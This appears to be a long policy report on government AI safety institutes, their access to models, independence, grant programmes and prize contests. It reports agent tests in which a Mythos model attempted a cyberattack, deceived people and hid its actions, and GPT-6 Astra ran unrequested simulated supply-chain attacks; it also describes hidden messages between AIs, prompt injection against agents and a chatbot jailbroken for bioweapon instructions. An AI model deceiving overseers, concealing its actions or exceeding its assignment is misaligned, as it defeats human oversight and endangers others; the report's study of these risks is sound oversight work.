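In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published in The New York Times. A government taskforce spent four months building a testing team, then became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Ministers promised that it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

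In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. According to the announcement, which the trade body ADS Group reprinted in *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech, and would work closely with the national security agencies. Its new partners included the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*.

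The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They study how much AI can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards work, whether models behave as intended, and how AI might influence people's views. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers.

Pay is a bigger obstacle than you would expect from the size of the budget. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000, and The Star reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Paying 100 scientists the maximum would take £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget, but paying them £1 million each would take more than all of it.

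The institute can face the same conflicts of interest as other assessors. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty", so they may hope to work next for a company whose models they test. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, which the Chancellor confirmed in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury did not say how long the money would last, although the same announcement spread £23 million for an AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, the AI Security Institute's annual budget will rise by about 60 percent, to £106 million. If it covers one year, the budget will nearly triple for that year and then fall back, which would complicate hiring scientists.

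The existing funding is easier to plan around because the 2025 Spending Review set departments' budgets for several years. It gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would cover more than three and a half years at £66 million a year.

### The American centre and other institutes

The American counterpart, which began as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It gets about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the summer of 2026, but by October the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

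It can do more than one would expect from its small budget. By May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other government agencies could join the tests, and the centre's agreements allowed for work in classified settings. It had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

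The centre tests for national security risks and is also the industry's main point of contact in the government. Hatheway objects that a point of contact isn't an independent evaluator. The two roles do conflict, since the centre's staff must keep companies willing to cooperate while looking for faults in their products.

Canada, Japan and Singapore have smaller institutes. Canada's began in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, and divides its work between government priorities and projects that academics propose. Japan's focuses on testing methods and guidance for businesses. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. The EU AI Office is a regulator, so it has the legal power to demand documents and access that the others have to request.

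An international network links these institutes so they can compare testing methods. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Methods are much easier to share than models, because a company that gives one government access to a model hasn't agreed to give other governments access. For example, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

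### Three British studies

The institute's research on persuasion needed the least special access. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Measuring real donations is a strength of the design, because people more readily say they have changed their minds than give money. But the ratio alone doesn't show how large the effect was. An AI system would be nearly three times as effective as a canvasser whether it raised 29p per conversation against the canvasser's 10p, or £29 against £10. The study was also a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. The AI Security Institute had published an earlier persuasion study in the journal *Science*.

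A university could have run the donation study, which Oxford helped to conduct, because it mainly required money, volunteers and models that could hold a good conversation. A company could have run it too, but would have had little reason to pay for public evidence that its products out-argue experts. For this kind of question, a public institute mainly contributes money and a willingness to investigate it.

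The institute's work on AI agents depended more on access. In the summer of 2026 it gave agents long, complicated tasks and watched how they behaved. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, one of Anthropic's Mythos models attempted a cyberattack, deceived people and tried to hide what it had done, although nobody had specifically told it to. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen such risks emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

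A single test run is weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves. Even 100 clean runs would leave some doubt, because an agent that misbehaves in 3 percent of runs has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through all 100 without misbehaving. The choice of tasks also matters, since an agent may behave well on easy tasks and badly when it gets stuck.

A university with a secure place to run them could do similar tests on agents that anyone can buy, but it could not have tested Mythos without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could have done the whole study itself and published it. Eastern Eye notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed similar incidents of their own, but companies choose which incidents to disclose.

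For its cyber research, the institute builds simulated computer networks and asks models to attack them. One exercise has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, according to The Star.

The institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. In *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), The Next Web reported that OpenAI gave the institute access to the model before release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs by tampering with software that others relied on, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and harmed no real organisation.

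Whether the difference could be due to chance depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would mean 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Because the filters were off, the results show what each model was inclined to do, not how often paying customers would see such attacks. They are still useful because filters sometimes fail.

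No university could have published this study at the time, because it needed an unreleased model without its filters. OpenAI could have published it, but readers would have had to trust the company's choice of test. The institute still depended on OpenAI to supply the model and turn off the filters. Although the institute tested the model before release, the results came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after AFP reported that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra.

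### Seventeen days without new models

The institute gets models to test through voluntary agreements, and events in 2026 showed that these are fragile. In April it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public because the model was capable of hacking. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

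The institute had lost this privilege by 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran under the title *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

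There was a reasonable argument for the delay. A model that finds flaws in software can endanger anyone who runs it, and an American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But British officials told the Financial Times that the loss of Mythos 5.1 pointed to growing protectionism among American technology companies.

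Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied the Americans to change their minds. The next day he confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports him admitting that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

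The institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so a similar seventeen-day interruption could easily cover the whole period in which a company is willing to give it access to a model.

The institute has no legal power to compel access, and giving it one would take new legislation. Even that power might not have helped in September, because the obstacle was another government with more influence over the companies. The best-funded institute also doesn't always have the best access, since American bodies could test Mythos 5.1 when the British institute, with about eight times the budget of the American centre, could not.

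When companies refuse access before release, the institute can still test products after release and study open models. For example, it found that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. This research is useful and no single company has much reason to do it, but the institute can't use it to find a problem in a closed model before people start using that model.

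Pre-release access also has limits even when everyone cooperates. The institute says that working with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", yet The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the training data and reward signals. The institute could then measure how much a new model flatters users before release, but would struggle to identify which part of the training caused it.

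### What the institute keeps private

The institute publishes many studies but shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified. In one test, its scientists got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, and publishing the answer would have defeated the purpose of the test.

Whether to name the chatbot is a harder question. The New York Times, whose reporter watched the test, agreed to withhold the name for safety reasons. This may stop criminals from using the flaw before the company fixes it, but it also spares the company some embarrassment and keeps customers from choosing a safer product. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI institute could do the same for most flaws and keep only the dangerous details secret for longer.

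Companies can influence what a safety institute publishes without a formal veto. They see its findings before publication so that they can fix faults in their models, and the institute needs their permission to test the next model. A company may be slower to grant that permission after a damaging report, and the institute's managers can anticipate this without being threatened.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether publishing a withheld study would help terrorists, upset a company or embarrass a minister. It would help if the institute published a list of its tests, giving the model, the dates, the level of access, whether the company asked for changes, and the reason for withholding any results. The American centre's total of more than 40 evaluations indicates how much work it has done, but a list would let Parliament or Congress ask about a particular test.

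The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and privately worry about the safety of new AI systems, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Companies would be unlikely to share their models with people who were free to discuss them. But an agreement that protects a company's secrets may also keep a scientist from revealing that her superiors ignored an alarming result. She would need a protected way to tell someone outside the institute, such as a parliamentary committee that can receive confidential evidence.

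### Working for ministers

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the technology department, so ministers control its budget and remit. It also has a direct tie to the prime minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became his AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) says that she would split her time between the two jobs.

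This closeness helps research reach people who can act on it. In November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They advised that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter before a committee of MPs the day after it was dated, a kind of attention few university researchers get.

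The institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to, as 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* makes clear. He wanted an international agreement on AI, and the letter supported his case. Publishing advice that undermined a prime minister's policy would be a better test of the institute's independence.

Burnham also gave the institute the new job of publishing details of international safety standards for other governments to discuss. Its scientists are well qualified for this, but the work will take up some of their time. They may also be less eager to publish research showing that a standard fails if they helped write it.

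The American centre has been less stable. Chris Fall became its director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. These changes don't prove that the centre's tests got worse, but it would be risky for a scientist to start a five-year study at a body whose name and leadership change so often.

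A legislature can make an institute more secure by giving it a multi-year budget, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a right to publish without their approval. Parliament gave Britain's official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, similar independence in 2011. But the intelligence agencies might share less with an AI institute that ministers didn't control.

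### Why the institutes leave out bias

The British government defends the narrower remit by saying that the institute should build up scientific evidence on the most serious risks, so that policymakers can keep the country safe as AI develops. The American centre likewise says that it measures "demonstrable risks", such as the risk that a hostile group could use a model to help make chemical or biological weapons.

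There is a good practical argument for having the institute focus on tests that few others can run. It has roughly 100 scientists, and a test for biological weapons needs secure premises and advice from people with access to state secrets. Few universities have either. By contrast, a graduate student with an ordinary account can send a model 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often it picks one name over the other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on some new roles, but they also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

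But the argument works only for questions that can be answered using the public product. The student can't find out whether a company's hiring tool has rejected more women than men in real use, because she doesn't have the records. An institute with good relations with the companies might ask for them, and could test for discrimination before release, when faults are easier to fix, but its security remit gives it little reason to do either.

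The remit is more flexible in practice than the announcement suggested. The institute studies persuasion because it could threaten elections or personal autonomy, and a sympathetic director might extend this work to chatbots that manipulate lonely teenagers. Researchers can't rely on that, since the next director may disagree.

A government that wants to keep its security institute small and specialised can assign other subjects to other bodies. Britain has done this with its AI Economics Institute, which studies jobs and living standards. A similar body to study discrimination would need its own scientists and its own agreements with companies, because the security institute's agreements may not cover that work.

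In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the AI centre, runs a consortium of about 280 members that includes a task group on the bias and limitations of generative AI. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

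## Public AI safety institutes as funders

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also pays researchers outside the government. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend and on keeping them under control when they don't.

### From call to award

The institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project to researchers anywhere in the world. Applicants had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, shortlisted teams would hear a week later and then have four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. A separate panel would assess the proposals, and applicants would learn the result in November. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification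 Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might argue for projects they had helped to design.

Each proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and come from a team that could deliver it. To count as innovative, it had to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. This criterion suits a search for new ideas, but it counts against proposals to repeat a company's safety test to check the published result. Companies have little reason to pay for such checks, so a public funder that wants them should probably give them a separate budget.

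UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

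### What a 7.5 percent success rate means

Sixty of the 800 applications won grants, a success rate of 7.5 percent. About one applicant in eight was shortlisted, and three in five of those got a grant.

The other 740 applications were not necessarily good research that lacked only money. An expression of interest takes little effort, and the rules let people send several. If another 800 people had sent hopeless proposals, the success rate would have halved without any worthwhile project losing out. Some rejected applicants may also have found money elsewhere. But the count leaves out people who never applied. The call lasted six weeks in the summer, PhD students could lead a project only if their university employed them, and researchers who studied discrimination could see from the rules that their work probably didn't qualify.

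OpenAI's contribution is better evidence of unmet demand. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) let the fund support more projects that had already passed expert review. Good proposals had therefore been waiting for money. The contribution pays for about 12 average grants. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects that received nothing would have cost about £18 million more, but some presumably failed on quality.

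The Alignment Project was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate, though its grants may run for up to two years.

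### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the total counts those credits at full value, the two companies account for nearly two-fifths of it. Anthropic backed the fund from the start and Microsoft joined when OpenAI did, but the government's announcements give no amount for either. The other backers include charities, venture investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

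OpenAI could not have set the scope of the first round, because applications closed five months before the government announced the company's contribution. OpenAI also says it did not influence the selection process. Anthropic and Amazon joined early enough to comment on the scope, but there is no sign that either narrowed it.

Company ideas could also have reached the fund without any payment. UK AISI wrote the research agenda, and its *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. UK AISI also names seven outside advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One was a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants.

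None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. A fund for technical research needs expert reviewers, and many of the best have ties to companies or want grants themselves. Under the institute's rules, reviewers were to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. If the institute published who judged each proposal and who stepped aside, outsiders could check how well this worked.

The rules for dividing the money deserve more attention. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. Suppose 70 proposals are good enough, public money covers the best 48, and a company pays for 12 more. If the company must fund the next 12 on the panel's list, it has no say in which projects it supports. If it can choose any 12 of the remaining 22, it can pass over a study of how its own chatbot deceives people, even if every project it funds is excellent. OpenAI's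 account suggests that its money followed the panel's list, but the rules left room for it to choose.

Funders could also affect what researchers publish. UK AISI told applicants that any publication restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before sharing results. Private investors could back for-profit applicants in exchange for shares, which gives them a reason to keep a valuable method secret. A public fund could instead make freedom to publish a condition of joining, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details.

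The institute already needs OpenAI's permission to test its unreleased models, so taking the company's money gives it a second reason not to upset OpenAI. The government could easily afford to replace OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is less than 5 percent of the extra £120 million that ministers promised the institute in October 2026. A sensible compromise would be to use company money for mathematics and other general research, and public money for studies of the companies' own products.

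### Which gaps the grants fill

The Alignment Project asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Its suggested subjects include information theory, economics and cognitive science. The table compares five of the 60 projects with what companies already do. The first three come from UK AISI, and the last two from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

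| Project | What it studies | Do companies already have reason to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, LawZero | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Little, since it departs from the way they build their products |
| Mechanism and information design, Yale and MIT | How incentives, rules and memory affect what an AI system does | Some, since it covers how systems adapt to users |
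| Precision optimisation, Stanford | A training method whose results are easier to predict | Yes, since it may also make training faster |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment, Stanford | How training can produce a dangerous system | Some, but competitors would benefit equally |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences, Stanford | What data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Yes, since it is close to their work on human feedback |

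Five projects are a small sample, and the institute chose three of them to show the range of its portfolio. But Scientist AI fits a known gap well, since Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design. The two projects that companies have most reason to pursue may still be worth funding, because academics will publish results that a company might keep private.

The grants do much less for the neglected questions about products in use. A study of flattery could qualify, since UK AISI told applicants that a proposal could cover sycophancy. It would be much harder to fit in a study of whether chatbots give patients bad advice, or whether hiring software rejects more women than men. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that UK AISI deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. But the reasons safety specialists underrate cryptography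 may differ from the reasons companies underrate harm to people who never bought their products.

Theory suits outside researchers because it doesn't require access to a company's records. OpenAI makes a similar case for funding independent conceptual work while companies study their own frontier models. This division of work makes some sense, but if public funders always followed it, nobody outside the companies would study the models people use.

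### Grants for AI in hospitals and power grids

An earlier British programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, came closer to the neglected questions. Its grantees study what happens when hospitals, banks or energy grids rely on AI, rather than studying a model alone. The institute announced the programme in 2024 with UK Research and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. By mid-2025 it had chosen 20 projects, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

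*UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that each award was worth up to £200,000 and that the total was about £4 million. If both figures are right, nearly all of the 20 projects received close to the maximum. The programme cost about one-seventh as much as the Alignment Project. A grant of this size could pay two researchers for a year to examine how doctors in one hospital use an AI system, but it would not support a national study of whether patients did better. Computer Weekly reported at the launch that the most promising proposals could receive further funding, and Cummings mentions plans for larger awards.

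The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on security problems such as AI misuse and attacks on safeguards. It asked for research that would not happen without the grant, a condition missing from the Alignment Project's five criteria. This condition matters for a remedy meant to fill gaps, because if a fund spends £10 million and half of the work would have gone ahead anyway, only £5 million has paid for new research. A funder can estimate that share by checking how many similar projects went ahead after it turned them down.

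The Challenge Fund also promised a shortlisting decision within two to four weeks of each application, so researchers could apply when they were ready. The whole process would take about ten weeks. The fund is separate from the similarly named £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund in the 2026 Budget, which, according to Professional Security, is meant to support British innovation in cyber defence.

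Canada's institute has a five-year budget, which makes it easier to plan a series of grants. Academics propose some of its projects. The institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also joined the Alignment Project, so Canada can support large international projects without building its own system for reviewing them.

### When the next round doesn't come

When the British government announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It also says there that the first round awarded more than £27 million. That was the total available in February, so the fund may have had little left for a second round.

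Some applicants could look to Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also backed the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* marked it as open in October 2026. The programme could suit someone trying to prove mathematically that a system is safe, but probably not a psychologist studying the system's users.

Cancelling the round also affects people who had planned for it. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round, but gave individual feedback only to shortlisted applicants. A university that expected another round might have kept a researcher on for a few months while she improved her application. After the cancellation, it would have less reason to take that risk again.

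Short grants make hiring difficult even when the money arrives on time. UK AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It also preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing. If a professor needs three months to recruit a postdoctoral researcher for a six-month project, half the grant period passes before work begins. When applicants raised this problem, UK AISI replied that they could build recruitment time into their plans. Even so, the safest applicant is a team that already employs everyone it needs, and funding that team may move skilled people between projects without adding anyone to the field.

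The programme would pay PhD students to work on a project but would not cover a full four-year PhD, so a supervisor with a two-year grant has to find the other two years of funding or choose a student who has already started. The funding agreement also ends if the lead researcher changes university, which makes moving jobs risky.

The institute normally pays monthly in arrears. A project with £450,000 over 18 months spends £25,000 a month, so its host has to cover at least the first month's bills itself. A university can do this easily, but a small nonprofit might struggle. The institute could allow one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

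These limits matter most for long studies of harms that develop slowly, such as a study that follows teenage chatbot users into adulthood. If the grant ends after the second survey, researchers may be unable to find the participants again, even if another funder steps in later.

The government could have divided the £27 million into three annual rounds of £9 million, each enough for about 20 average projects. Rejected applicants could then have improved their proposals for the next round, and universities could have hired people with more confidence. But two-thirds of the research would have started later, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had warned that progress on alignment was already too slow for the pace of AI development. The government could instead have awarded most of the money at once and kept, say, £7 million to extend the projects that went well. At the average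 grant, it would have funded about 15 fewer projects at the start, but some of the funded projects could have kept the researchers they had just trained.

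## Prizes, bounties and purchase commitments

A grant pays researchers before anyone knows whether their idea will work. A government can instead wait and pay for results. A prize goes to whoever achieves a stated result first or best. A bounty pays for each flaw that someone finds in an existing system. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a future product at an agreed price if it meets a specification.

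### Who bears the risk of failure

A funder that gives a grant chooses the team and loses its money if the project fails. In a prize contest, teams decide whether to enter, and the losers cover their own costs. The funder doesn't have to know which approach is best, which helps when the answer may come from someone it has never heard of. But it must know what result it wants and roughly what that result is worth.

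Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, an overview of this field, the choice among them depends on what the sponsor knows, and public rewards work best for inventions that are valuable to society and easy to define. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise argue that economists can compare these methods only for a given kind of research.

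Spulber (2014) argues in *Prices versus Prizes* against replacing market prices with government prizes, because prices guide inventors towards what is worth inventing. This is a good reason not to offer prizes for things customers already pay for. The objection is weaker when the benefits go to people who never buy the product, since the market price doesn't reflect those benefits.

Suppose a team must spend $100,000 to compete for a $1 million prize and has a 5 percent chance of winning. Its expected winnings are $50,000, so on average it loses $50,000 by entering. To break even, it would need a 10 percent chance or a $2 million prize, but a larger prize may attract more teams, which reduces each one's chance. If 20 equally good teams compete for the $1 million prize, they spend $2 million in total.

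Organisers can take on some of this risk. If they pay $60,000 of the team's costs upfront, the team risks only $40,000 for expected winnings of $50,000. Paying all 20 teams would cost $1.2 million, more than the prize, so it makes sense to hold a cheap first round and support only the finalists. Amazon funded every team in its 2025 Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, and that the winners got more.

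A team that has already done the work might spend only $2,000 to prepare an entry, which would make the same 5 percent chance worth $48,000 after costs. Prizes therefore attract finished projects, and a funder may reward research that would have existed anyway.

### When a prize is suitable

A prize is suitable if the organisers can specify the result beforehand, judges can recognise it without much effort, nobody can easily win without solving the real problem, and contestants can get what they need to compete.

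A government could, for example, offer a prize for software that protects AI agents from hidden instructions, such as text concealed in a web page that tells an agent to email its user's files to a stranger. To win, the software would have to catch 95 percent of such attacks in a secret set of tests while blocking no more than 1 percent of ordinary tasks. A computer could score the entries. Keeping the tests secret would stop teams from tuning their software to them, and the 1 percent limit would stop a team from winning with software that blocks everything. Amazon's challenge penalised defenders that refused too much for the same reason. Contestants could build and test their software on open models.

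A prize for explaining why GPT-4o became so flattering would be a bad idea, because neither the contestants nor the judges would have OpenAI's training records.

### What AI safety contests have paid for

| Contest | Purse | Entries | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 paid | 197 proposals | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered, $55,000 paid | 99 | 11 |
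| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | $29.5 million | 42 teams | 7 finalists, 3 final prizes |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | Thousands of people | 161 people |

The two contests from 2022 illustrate how much a prize depends on specifying the result to be rewarded. In one, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked how to make an AI report what it knows even when people would believe something else. In its running example, a thief steals a diamond and hacks the camera guarding it so that the video looks normal. The AI should still report that the diamond is gone.

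Nobody knew what a full solution would look like, so the center paid for proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had published. One group of proposals would reward an AI for answers that were useful to a second AI. The center objected that the first AI could pass hidden messages to the second through its choice of words. Proposals that failed for this simple reason received at most an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Those that only a subtler kind of hidden message could defeat won between $5,000 and $20,000.

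The judges admitted that they made "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly inconsistent standards. They found several new ideas, but most entries explored approaches that the center had already considered. A funder that chooses among grant applications can notice such duplication and pay for only one version. The entries here were only proposals, so the duplication wasted less work than it would have in a contest to build finished systems.

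The Inverse Scaling Prize had a clearer target. It sought tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a winning entry that asked models to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending.

A contestant could have cheated by marking correct answers as wrong, so the organisers paid people to check a sample of each winning entry's answers. A contestant might also have chosen questions that happened to confuse one company's models. To guard against this, the organisers tested entries on private models provided by Anthropic and DeepMind.

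The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, offered a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. McKenzie and colleagues awarded none of these because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world. The 11 winners each received a third prize of $5,000, so the organisers kept most of the money. This was a sensible way to avoid overpaying for minor results, but researchers who expect organisers to keep the large prizes may not attempt an expensive project.

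The prize found real weaknesses in the models of the time, but they were a poor guide to larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) repeated the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute, and some of the trends reversed. An organiser that wants to know whether a weakness persists should set aside money to repeat the winning tests.

SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 in April 2025. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to measure.

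One winner, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. The American and British safety institutes and Anthropic have all used it, but *BountyBench* (2025) cites the institutes' use of Cybench in joint testing in 2024, before SafeBench announced its winners. AgentDojo, another $50,000 winner, tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. According to Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, it had already appeared at a major conference in 2024. Both benchmarks are useful, but that doesn't show that the prize caused anyone to make them. SafeBench opened in March 2024, so it may have encouraged some of the work. The organisers could find out by asking winners what they would have done without the prize.

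Contests get many entries when entrants can easily obtain what they need. In 2025 OpenAI held a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss, a model anyone could download. ndurner, a participant, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it drew more than 600 submissions. Jurors from frontier developers volunteered their time, and fifteen of the successful teams presented their findings.

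### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest of these contests. Teams built AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The contest was about the security of ordinary software rather than the behaviour of AI models, but it is a detailed example of how a government can use a prize to get an AI tool built.

DARPA shared the risk with the teams. Trail of Bits, a small security company that reached the final, received $2 million to improve its system beforehand, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the seven finalists also got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final.

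The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real software, so they knew most of the answers in advance. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of them and fixed 43. The teams also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. They found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86 percent in the final. AI models improved over that year too, so the contest can't account for all of the improvement.

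To discourage guessing, DARPA reduced a team's points on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right half the time lost only 6 percent of its points, but the penalty rose steeply at lower accuracy. Fewer than a third of the patches submitted by a team called Theori were valid. Without the penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million. Instead, it finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million.

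A contest that relies only on automatic checks could pay for many bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues ran two AI patching tools on the planted flaws and had experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38 percent of one tool's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the software from crashing but didn't fix the cause. Running the tools cost about $340 in model fees, while checking their patches took two weeks of expert time.

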